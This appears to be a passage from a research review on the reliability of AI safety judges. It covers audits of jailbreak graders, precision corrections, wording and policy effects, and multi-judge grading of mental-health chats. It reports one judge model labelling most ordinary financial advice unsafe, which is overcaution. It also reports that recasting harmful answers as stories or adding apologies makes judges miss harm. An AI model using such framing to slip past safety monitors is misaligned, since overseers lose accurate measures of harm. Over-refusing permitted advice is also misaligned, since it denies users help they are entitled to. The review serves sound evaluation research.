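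Annotators saw the original request and the answer, and rated the answer on the five-level scale from the first section, where levels 3 to 5 count as harmful. At level 1 the model refuses outright. At level 2 it seems to engage but redirects or avoids the request. At level 3 it gives some relevant information, but with heavy caveats or missing steps. The labels record willingness to comply, so a failed attempt to help, such as code that would never run, still counts as harmful and is not one of the false alarms in this audit.

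Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used Labelbox, a data-labelling company, for the other 4,272. Labelbox annotators first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 assignments and found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful. This agreement is reassuring, but the check was small, and the researchers report no separate figure for answers near the line between levels 2 and 3, where people are most likely to disagree.

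*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the total as 6,442 in its introduction but 6,642 in its abstract, and the second figure is the sum of the two batches. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that there are fewer answers at each higher level of the scale. The paper's ICML 2026 conference listing keeps the total of 6,642 and the claim that judges often perform near chance.

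People considered nearly four in five of the flagged answers harmless. This is the audit's clearest evidence of overcounting, although the paper calls the mix "relatively balanced". The pooled figure doesn't measure StrongREJECT's precision (the share of flags that are correct) for any particular graded model, because it depends on how many answers each model and prompting method contributed.

### Four judges on a balanced subset

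Schwinn and colleagues cut the set to 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of graded model and prompting method. They used it to compare Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. Because of the equal split, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, and a judge that flags everything scores 50%.

The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests (a Youden's J of −0.10) and 58% accurate on the 27B Gemma's (a J of 0.16). Averaged over judges and prompting methods, the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'.

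The evidence that accuracy is low is stronger than the evidence about which model is hardest to judge. The 20 pairings of model and prompting method have about 137 answers each on average, so the margin of error on one accuracy figure is about eight points either way. The 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and it is one contrast picked from 80 combinations of judge, model and prompting method.

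A badly placed threshold could also make a judge look this inaccurate. To check, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

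Combining the judges didn't help either. For some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, and their average scores didn't clearly follow the human ratings. A majority vote improves accuracy only if judges make different mistakes, and these judges tended to make the same ones. Schwinn and colleagues collected 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, and released them as a test set, JudgeStressTest. If those answers came from the balanced subset, they make up 35% of it, compared with the about 24% expected from four judges with 55% accuracy and unrelated errors.

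The overlap also shows in individual judges' accuracies. Three judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but their accuracies fell to between 17% and 30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong.

The paper's other new dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. With about 27 balanced answers per request, picking the best 41 of 100 equally difficult requests would raise measured accuracy by roughly five to nine points. ReliableBench also leaves out the kinds of harm that judges find hardest, so a model that does well on it could still be unsafe in those areas.

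### How selection by StrongREJECT lowers accuracy

An invented example shows how much the screening step can matter. Suppose that of a model's 10,000 answers, 500 are harmful, 8,000 are plain refusals and 1,500 are safe discussions of a dangerous subject. A screening judge flags 80% of the harmful answers, 60% of the discussions and none of the refusals. A second judge has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the first judge's.

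| Second judge's performance | All 10,000 answers | The 1,300 answers that the screening judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 91% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 60% |

The second judge is no worse at grading the flagged answers, but the flagged set excludes the refusals it always recognised. If both judges tend to misjudge the same discussions, the second judge's accuracy on the flagged set falls below 60%.

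Specialists in diagnostic testing call this verification bias. It arises when only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one. Researchers then usually can't estimate how many ill people the first test missed, and the healthy people who remain in the study are the ones who look most ill.

The HarmBench classifier does much better on answers that no judge has screened. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested it on 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set and found 90% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.974. The comparison is imperfect because the graded models and labelling rules differ, and HarmBench's developers built that set to validate this classifier. Still, screening by a judge and a real change in difficulty could together produce a fall of about this size, from 90% to between 45% and 58%.

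Answers to adversarial prompts are hard to judge even when they aren't selected because a judge flagged them. The group of judges that Maple and colleagues chose for the MLCommons benchmark missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, a balanced accuracy of about 73%.

Selection could also distort the comparison between graded models. StrongREJECT may wrongly flag rambling answers from one model and cautious discussions from another, so the four judges would classify different kinds of answers for each model. Controlled tests that change the style of an answer but keep its content are needed to show whether wording itself causes the errors. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that the StrongREJECT filter had probably removed many refusals from the early stages.

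### Multiplying a success rate by precision

Studies of attacks usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers to it, so a method that generates more answers gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe answers. With 10,000 safe answers, at least one flag is almost certain.

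Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. On Gemma-3-1B's answers, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The corrected rate is roughly the chance that a request has at least one flagged answer and that a flagged answer picked at random is really harmful. This rate can be too low for a method that produces many flagged answers per request, because an answer that wasn't picked may be harmful.

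They also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is 71%, and for ten it is 92%. But flagged answers to the same request are often alike, and if a judge wrongly flags the same harmless reply every time, collecting ten is no more useful than collecting one.

Precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed harm. In the notation used earlier, precision is p·Se/m, where m is the reported harm rate, so

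m × precision = p·Se

The product is the share of answers that are harmful and that the judge caught. It equals the true rate p only if the judge catches everything. For the example judge from the first section, with its sensitivity of 0.70, the correction gives

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2% | 40% |
| Reported rate | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Precision | 42% | 96% |
| Reported rate × precision | 1.4% | 28% |

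Both corrected rates are 30% too low. The correction turns Model A's overcount into an undercount, and makes Model B's existing undercount slightly worse.

Precision also changes with the base rate, as it does between Models A and B, so a researcher can't apply a judge's precision on one model to another. Multiplying Model B's reported rate by Model A's precision would give 12%, less than a third of the true rate. In *CompOrca* (2026), only 1.28% of about four million training examples were refusals. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, found 96.8% of those refusals, but only 19.5% of its refusal labels were correct, judged against another automated system's labels.

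A complete correction needs a second term for the harm among unflagged answers:

true rate = m × precision + (1−m) × (share of unflagged answers that are harmful)

The audit of StrongREJECT's flags has no data for that second term, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some for a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two annotators labelled 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They found that only one of the unsafe labels was wrong, but 13 of the answers labelled safe were harmful. If the judge reported a harm rate of 10% on answers like these, multiplying by precision would give 9.9%, while the complete formula would give 21.6%.

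*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found more missed harm than false alarms. In its first round, human labels differed from the judge's on 84 answers, 74 of them apparent misses. After reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts, 58 misses and eight false alarms remained. Reviewing only the disagreements favours the judge, since relabelling them can remove apparent mistakes but not reveal new ones.

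Gao's tests of small language models as judges show that the correction can fail badly. People labelled about 45% of the 596 answers harmful. The published figures imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged 53%, which the correction lowers to 44%. Qwen2.5-3B flagged only 3%, which the correction lowers to 2.7%. Gao recommends reporting precision-corrected rates but says that they don't fix low sensitivity. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a small grader reported 0.0% compliance on a set of answers where people found many compliant ones. The correction can't raise that rate because it works by multiplying the reported rate, which is zero.

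A judge can miss most of the harm in one graded model and very little in another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that lead up to a harmful request, compares human labels with a GPT judge on five models. Its published agreement, kappa and false positive rates are enough to recover the counts, which fit 149 answers per model:

| Graded model | Percent agreement | Harmful by human label | Flagged by the GPT judge | Judge's sensitivity |
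|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 72% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 89% | 70% | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 93% | 87% | 92% |

DeepSeek-7B is by far the safest of the five models by the judge's labels, but about as unsafe as GPT-4.1-mini by human labels. The judge correctly flagged five of DeepSeek-7B's answers and flagged no others, so an audit of flagged answers would have shown perfect precision and left the 3% unchanged. Llama Guard, the other judge in the comparison, had a sensitivity between 76% and 91% on all five models.

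The exact figures call for some caution because the success rates in *MultiBreak*'s main results, as scored by a GPT judge, are much higher than those in the human-labelled sample, at 27% for DeepSeek-7B and 48% for Qwen3-8B. Either the sample wasn't random or the judge was different, and the paper does name GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another. The paper doesn't explain why the judge missed so much on the first three models.

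### An audit that included unflagged answers

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on the same data with the same method, but with different random seeds, fail on the same prompts. They used 150 models with one billion parameters each, and counted an answer as a failure if WildGuard didn't classify it as a refusal. Failures could therefore include harmless answers to harmful requests. They also checked WildGuard's accuracy on both the answers it had classified as refusals and those it hadn't.

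Two of the researchers labelled answers without knowing which model had written them or what WildGuard had decided. In a sample of 383 answers to jailbreak prompts, weighted to represent all 150 models, they counted 29.7% as non-refusals, while WildGuard counted 54.9%. WildGuard detected non-refusals with a sensitivity of 0.977 and a precision of 0.528. It labelled 25.9% of all answers as compliance when they were refusals, and 0.7% as refusals when they complied.

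The audit of StrongREJECT's flags also found overcounting, with other judges and other graded models. Because Chang and colleagues included unflagged answers, they could show that WildGuard missed very few harmful ones. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 0.80, which is poor for a measuring instrument but well above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Another of their samples shows directly how selection affects accuracy. It contained 1,200 answers from 15 models, and the researchers deliberately took 40% of them from cases where WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, disagreed. WildGuard was right on 75.8% of the sample. Weighting each answer by how common its type was raised the figure to 88.0%. Schwinn and colleagues can't reweight their results this way, because unflagged answers had no chance of entering their sample. In the weighted data, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were right between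 91% and 95% of the time when they agreed, so agreement between judges is better evidence of a correct label in an ordinary mix of answers than in a set of likely false alarms.

Other studies have reported higher agreement for WildGuard. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that it matched the human majority on 96% of 50 answers from five other models, even though 36 of the 50 prompts came from WildJailbreak, one of the two sources on which Chang and colleagues found it weakest. However, a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error, and the study excluded degenerate answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard agreed with people on 96.3% of the answers on which annotators agreed with each other, but on 89.5% of the full set. Excluding contested answers raises a judge's measured agreement with humans, while keeping only flagged answers lowers it.

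The human labels in the WildGuard audit are open to question too. On a third set, of 1,200 answers from four models, the annotators initially disagreed on 332. In 152 of those cases, one chose "refusal" and the other "non-harmful compliance", and the same person chose "refusal" 145 times. That person had registered the study's predictions, and where the two had disagreed, the final labels matched theirs about twice as often as the other annotator's. A more lenient idea of compliance would raise the human rate and shrink WildGuard's overcount.

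Chang and colleagues multiplied WildGuard's rates by its precision, which lowered the average failure rate of the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. The correction is reasonable for the average because WildGuard missed so little harm. But they had too few labels to calculate precision for each model, so they calculated one figure for each of the two prompt sources and applied it to every model. The correction therefore can't fix comparisons between models if WildGuard's error rates differ between them.

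They tested whether precision depended on the training data. The estimates for the 25 datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.89, but each was based on about 16 answers, and the variation was no larger than chance could explain (p = 0.32). They note that this result isn't evidence that the error rates are equal.

The four-model set has more labels per model, and two of its models differ only in their pretraining seed. WildGuard gave both a failure rate of 49.3%, while human labels gave rates of 26.7% and 33.9%. The published figures imply that WildGuard wrongly labelled about 32% of the first model's refusals as compliance, and 25% of the second's. With fewer than 300 answers per model, all to the same 100 prompts, the seven-point difference could be chance. If it is real, even two models trained in the same way can need different corrections.

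## How wording and type of harm change a judge's verdict

Wording alone can change a judge's error rates. Audits like those of StrongREJECT and WildGuard can't show this, but researchers found it by rewording answers without changing their meaning and running the judge again. Errors also seem to vary with the type of harm, though the evidence for that is less direct.

### Apologies, invented sources and extra words

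*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers sampled answers from five chat models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. Each judge had to choose the safer answer in each pair or mark a tie.

They then added features they considered irrelevant to safety. One was an opening sentence that apologised and refused, placed before the full original answer. Others were an invented source, a closing offer of more help, and a longer wording with the same content. They also swapped the order of the two answers.

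In the first test, the judge compared each answer with an edited copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the copy minus the percentage for the original. In the second test, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers added the feature to all of one model's answers. The score is the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points.

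| Added feature | Edited copy against original, range over 11 judges | Change in a model's win rate, range over 11 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Coming first in the pair | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, with a score of +97, although the rest of the text was identical. Command R had the opposite bias, at −49, so apologising could help a model with one judge and hurt it with another.

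The result for invented sources is harder to interpret. A false claim with a fake citation is arguably more harmful than the same claim without one, so a judge that marks it down may be right. New human labels for the edited answers would have settled this, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report any.

Most safety evaluations grade one answer at a time, so these pairwise scores don't carry over to them directly. If a judge gave every answer a hidden harm score and an apology lowered that score slightly, the apology would decide any comparison between an answer and its apologetic copy, because the two would differ in nothing else. The same reduction would change the label of a single answer only if that answer was already close to the line between harmful and safe. A score of +97 therefore doesn't mean that an apology hides 97% of harmful answers. Even in pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's bias shrank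 to 15 points when the two answers differed in more than the apology.

Single-answer grading avoids the order effect because the judge reads only one answer at a time. But if two models both apologise, the judge's bias toward apologetic answers largely cancels when it compares them. When it labels their answers separately, the bias can lower both models' reported harm rates, and by different amounts if one model apologises more.

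A judge that often agrees with people can still be swayed by these effects. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of the 11 judges, at 71%, and an apology score of +66. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, at 62%, but an apology score of only −2. If most of the safe answers in a test set open with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by recognising apologies. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in different directions, reduced the effects of apology and order but didn't remove them.

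### The same answers as lists, news and stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording a single answer changes a judge's verdict. The study took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. A language model rewrote each answer as a bullet list, as a formal news item and as a story, and was instructed to keep the meaning, keywords and information. People then labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases.

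Four open safety judges labelled every version. The last two columns below show the share of all 100 answers that each judge would report as harmful, calculated from its published error rates. The correct share, based on human labels, is always 50%.

| Judge | Missed harm: original | List | News | Story | Reported harm rate: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
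| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |

The HarmBench classifier missed six of the 50 harmful answers in their original wording and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. If a developer's old model wrote like the originals and its new one wrote stories, this judge would show harm falling by 16 points even though only the style had changed. Llama Guard 3 would show harm rising by four points.

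The story style led three of the judges to flag both harmful and safe text less often, much as a higher flagging threshold would. For example, the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%, and WildGuard's fell from 12% to 6%. WildGuard's reported harm rate fell by eight points, but its accuracy fell by only two because fewer false alarms offset most of the extra misses.

With only 50 harmful answers, the size of these effects is uncertain. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are too many to be due to chance, but WildGuard's five could be. The human labels were only "harmful" or "safe", so they wouldn't show whether a story had made instructions vaguer but still harmful. Some of the extra misses could therefore come from milder harm, which would be the spectrum effect again, rather than from style alone.

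In separate tests of deliberate attempts to deceive the judges, Eiras and colleagues found that some missed far more harm.

### Which types of harm judges agree on

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also broke down agreement with people by type of harm. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71% across the judges, but the categories differed widely:

| Type of harm | Pairs of answers | Agreement with people, range over 11 judges |
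|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 1,152 | 66–78% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47–73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% |

Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse, the category with the highest agreement for nearly every judge, and this raises the overall figures. If all five categories had equal weight, Llama 3 70B's agreement would be 65% instead of 71%.

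Some of the variation has causes other than the type of harm. Specialists from an outside company annotated the child-abuse pairs and agreed with one another 97% of the time, so those labels may be less noisy. The judge and the annotators also had different instructions for pairs in which both answers were equally safe. The judge had to call a tie, but annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written answer. This lowers agreement in any category with many such pairs, even if the judge assesses that type of harm well.

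*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares overt harm, such as violence, with advice and decisions in fields like finance. GPT-4o mini answered 56 prompts about overt harm and 300 about advice and decisions, including requests to estimate a person's credit score or decide on a loan. Six language models then judged each answer on safety and five other criteria. The study has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

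The six judges gave the same safety label more often on violence than on advice. On average, two judges agreed on 92% of the English violence answers and 74% of the advice answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice, so agreement on advice was no better than chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for nearly all of this gap. It labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the stated grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The published averages across all the languages tested imply that the other five judges agreed with one another on about 93% of the advice and 91% of the violence answers. The other five weren't necessarily right, because the judging prompt lists advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, as an example of unsafe content.

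Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi to check whether each judge's verdicts stayed consistent. They conclude that judges are more consistent on violence than on advice, and the alpha values support this conclusion. Across the five judges with an alpha value for both sets, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and from 0.09 to 0.58 on advice. Alpha is undefined for GPT-4o mini on advice because it labelled every answer safe in every language.

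Averaged over the six judges, however, percent agreement was about the same on violence (93%) and advice (94%). Most judges called nearly all the advice safe, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa, so the low alpha on advice doesn't show that translation changed the judges' verdicts more on advice than on violence.

GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or replied with standard disclaimers, but it usually answered the requests for advice. Judges may have been steadier on violence because refusals are easy to recognise.

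In another test of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, such as more formally, more briefly or with the verdict at the end. Four of the judges gave two versions of the same answer the same safety label at least 97% of the time. Haiku did so 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78%. Some rewrites made the advice more cautious or more forceful, though, and a person might reasonably label those differently. A change of label is harder to justify when the answer has only been translated. Gemini labeled a one-sentence credit-score estimate safe in English but labeled the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked an explanation or disclaimer.

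### What judges do with a different safety policy

Haiku's verdicts on advice suggest that training can give a judge its own standard for what counts as unsafe. A developer would normally try to override that standard by writing a policy into the judge's prompt.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether that works with 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. Their main experiments label users' prompts rather than models' answers, but tests on answers showed a similar pattern. They wrote two variants of a policy close to those of the large AI companies. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including neutral information.

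The new policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by as much as 15 points. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, accuracy changed by no more than two points. A judge can therefore match human labels well under an ordinary policy without making much use of the policy's text.

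The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't clash with what they had learned. Under a policy that declared only ball sports unsafe, most of them correctly labelled over 95% of a set of texts about sports and other topics. But when the researchers applied the same rule to the multilingual prompts, which include harmful ones but none about sport, the Claude models mislabelled between 15% and 35% of the prompts.

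Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed when the policy changed. Alloula and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges could apply the new policies but reverted to a learned boundary when the task was about safety. That seems likely, but some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions. The "A" and "B" prompt tied each kind of content directly to a label, whereas the safety prompt required the judge to rate severity first and then convert the rating into a verdict.

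In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much more flexible judges. They had four language models judge records of AI agents at work, and switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should. But Weng and colleagues relaxed one general threshold and deliberately included many borderline cases, whereas the first variant in the other study reversed the usual treatment of whole topics. A judge might adapt to the first kind of change but not the second.

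Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt is run again. With a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

A judge's fixed boundary between safe and unsafe affects a comparison of models most where the developer's policy differs from it. If the policy permits frank information about self-harm but the judge treats it as unsafe, false alarms will be concentrated in that category. A model that discusses self-harm openly will then receive more of them than one that changes the subject.

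### From single answers to whole models

If a judge catches some types of harm more often than others, its sensitivity depends on which types the graded model produces, as it depended on the mix of full and partial compliance for Models C and D. The same applies to wording, such as whether the model puts partial help inside a story, a warning or a lesson.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, provide error rates by category for a real judge. At Microsoft, they had people label 1,250 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for four types of harm, and compared the labels with those of a GPT-5 grader. Their published counts give the following:

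| Type of harm | Harmful answers by human label | Caught by the grader | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 33 | 21 | 64% | 9.7% |
| Hate | 37 | 18 | 49% | 4.0% |
| Sexual content | 58 | 24 | 41% | 1.9% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 7 | 39% | 3.5% |

Chance could produce differences in sensitivity this large across the four categories (p is about 0.18), because so few answers were harmful. The differences in false positive rate are much more reliable, because each rate is based on about 1,200 answers. Measured against human labels, the grader's false positive rate was five times as high for violence as for sexual content.

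Many of these errors also involved wording. Two language models sorted the errors by cause, and a third settled disagreements. They attributed 63 of the 76 misses to educational or explanatory framing, which included fiction and history. Of the 233 false alarms, 143 were safe answers that merely used words associated with harm, sometimes in a refusal or in advice for someone in crisis. But Hu and colleagues sorted only the errors. If most of the harmful answers the grader caught were also written in an educational style, the framing wouldn't explain the misses.

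The rates for violence and sexual content can show what a difference in category mix would do. Suppose that Models E and F answer the same prompts, half about violence and half about sex, and that 10% of each model's answers are harmful. For Model E, 80% of the harmful answers are about violence. For Model F, 80% are about sex. The judge catches 64% of the violent harm and 41% of the sexual harm, so its sensitivity is

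Model E: 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.41 = 0.59

Model F: 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.41 = 0.46

Suppose also that the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe answers about violence and 2% of safe answers about sex. Because Model F's violent answers are mostly harmless, it has more safe answers about violence for the judge to flag by mistake:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.46 |
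| False positive rate | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Reported harm rate | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The judge's sensitivity is 13 points lower for Model F than for Model E, but the reported rates of harm differ by less than one point. This is partly because harm is rare and partly because the extra false alarms for Model F offset some of the extra misses. If 40% of answers were harmful, as can happen under attack, the reported rates would be 26.4% for Model E and 22.8% for Model F.

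The choice of prompts can matter more. If an evaluator tested Model E on prompts that were 80% about violence and Model F on prompts that were 80% about sex, their safe answers would split the same way. The judge would then report a rate of 13.5% for Model E and 7.8% for Model F, even though the true rate was still 10% for both.

Real models differ in both wording and type of failure. Yang, Huang and colleagues gave four models the same 9,415 risky prompts in Chinese (*Who Judges the Judges?*, 2026). Stock refusal phrases appeared in 12% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers and 53% of Qwen3.5's. On the adversarial prompts, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rate of unsafe answers in six of seven harm categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate in the seventh, sexual content, at 32%, although its rate across all categories was 25%, compared with Kimi's 30%. These rates are based mainly on labels from other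 language models, and experts checked a sample.

Sexual content therefore made up a larger share of DeepSeek's failures than of Kimi's, but the gap was much smaller than 80% against 20%. If a seventh of the prompts had been about sex, the shares would be about 18% for DeepSeek and at most 15% for Kimi. With the sensitivities in the example, the judge's overall sensitivity would differ by only about one percentage point between the two models. So when models answer the same prompts, category mix may be a minor cause of differing error rates, unless a developer has trained one of the models to refuse a particular type of harm.

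Yang and colleagues also found that judges disagreed with the reference labels more often in some categories than in others. On adversarial prompts, six of their seven judges disagreed with 14% to 24% of the labels, depending on the judge and the category. Disagreement was highest in the two categories where unsafe answers were most common. These judges missed many unsafe answers in general, so the higher share of unsafe answers could explain much of that pattern even if no category was harder to judge.

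The evidence for wording is stronger. *Know Thy Judge* shows by experiment that a change of style can triple the harm that a judge misses, and the refusal phrases show that graded models have different verbal habits. It is still an inference that these habits explain the gaps in error rates between real models. None of these studies showed that the gap between two models closes when their answers share a style and a category mix. A test of this would also have to rule out differences in severity and any leniency towards a judge's own model family.

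## Three judges grading three models' mental-health conversations

When a single judge grades every model, nobody can tell whether it favours its own model family or is right about which answers are better. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used three models as both writers and judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model replied to 20 scripted conversations about mental health, companionship or coaching, in which the user gradually reveals a crisis, grows too attached to the chatbot or asks for advice on a sensitive subject. Each conversation had ten turns and was run five times, so each model wrote 1,000 messages.

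Each model then graded all 3,000 messages using the same prompt. It scored each message from 0 to 5 on six qualities, and a weighted average of those scores gives the overall score. It also answered yes or no to whether the turn showed any crisis. In this section, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 refer to the judges, and company names refer to the models that wrote the messages.

### How many failures each judge reported

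Gemini was the most lenient judge, with an average overall score of 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. Keeman and Keeman also counted failures, meaning turns that scored below a fixed threshold:

| Quality (failure threshold) | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling (below 2.5) | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundary safety (below 2.0) | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
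| Advice safety (below 3.0) | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Gemini reported about a third as many failures in crisis handling as the other two judges, and only a tenth as many advice failures as Claude. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between judges, was 0.77 for crisis handling, one of the highest values in the study. Alpha can therefore be high even when one judge reports three times as many failures as another.

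Keeman and Keeman write that leniency alone would be tolerable, because a uniform shift cancels when the same judge compares two models. That is true of average scores but not of failure rates. Suppose a strict judge gives Model G a score of 1 on 10% of turns, 2 on 20% and 4 on the rest, and gives Model H a 1 on 25%, a 2 on 5% and a 4 on the rest. If scores below 2.5 count as failures, both models fail on 30% of turns. With a lenient judge that adds one point to every score, the failure rates become 10% for Model G and 25% for Model H, although the gap between their average scores is still 0.15.

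### The psychologist's scores

A judge that reports few failures is undercounting only if it missed real ones. To check the judges, a psychologist scored a sample of the messages on the same scales, and 173 of them also had complete scores from all three judges. The table shows how far each judge's average was above or below the psychologist's. The number in brackets is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement between numerical scores, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement.

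| Quality | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling (about 11 turns) | +1.89 (0.15) | −0.40 (0.20) | −0.11 (0.71) | +0.26 (0.47) |
| Boundary safety (about 109) | +0.49 (0.59) | −0.53 (0.62) | −0.64 (0.72) | −0.10 (0.69) |
| Advice safety (about 24) | −0.04 (0.47) | −1.04 (0.46) | −0.75 (0.49) | −0.56 (0.53) |
| Empathy | +0.59 (0.05) | −0.25 (0.35) | +0.28 (0.02) | +0.21 (0.18) |
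| Affective complexity (about 52) | +0.42 (0.47) | −0.73 (0.60) | +0.59 (0.33) | +0.09 (0.66) |
| Tone consistency | +0.14 (−0.01) | −0.59 (0.07) | −0.19 (0.00) | −0.21 (0.06) |

The evidence that Gemini undercounts failures is strongest for crisis handling, where it scored almost two points above the psychologist, though on only about 11 turns. On advice, Gemini's average was the closest to the psychologist's, and the other two judges were much stricter. If the psychologist is right, Claude's 15.3% failure rate is more likely to be too high than Gemini's 1.5% is to be far too low. On boundaries, Gemini was too lenient by about as much as the others were too strict, so the psychologist's failure rate may well lie between 5.4% and 28.6%.

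Keeman and Keeman reply that the psychologist is, by his own account, lenient on advice because of his medical background. He tends to consider advice safe until it names a specific dose, and he gave a 5 to one message about coming off an antidepressant that the judges scored 1 or 2. He also tolerates more warmth than the rubric allows when someone is in acute crisis. They therefore side with the stricter judges on advice and boundaries, but with the psychologist on empathy, where he gave low scores to warm but hollow replies that the judges rated highly. These choices are defensible for a safety screen, but they change the standard for an undercount from one quality to the next, and no second clinician has checked where it should be.

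The psychologist also helped design the scoring system. The study compares his scores with the judges' for each quality, but not separately for each company's messages. That breakdown would have about 58 messages per company, and only about four on crisis handling. It is therefore unknown whether any judge agreed with him more on one model than on another.

### The crisis flag

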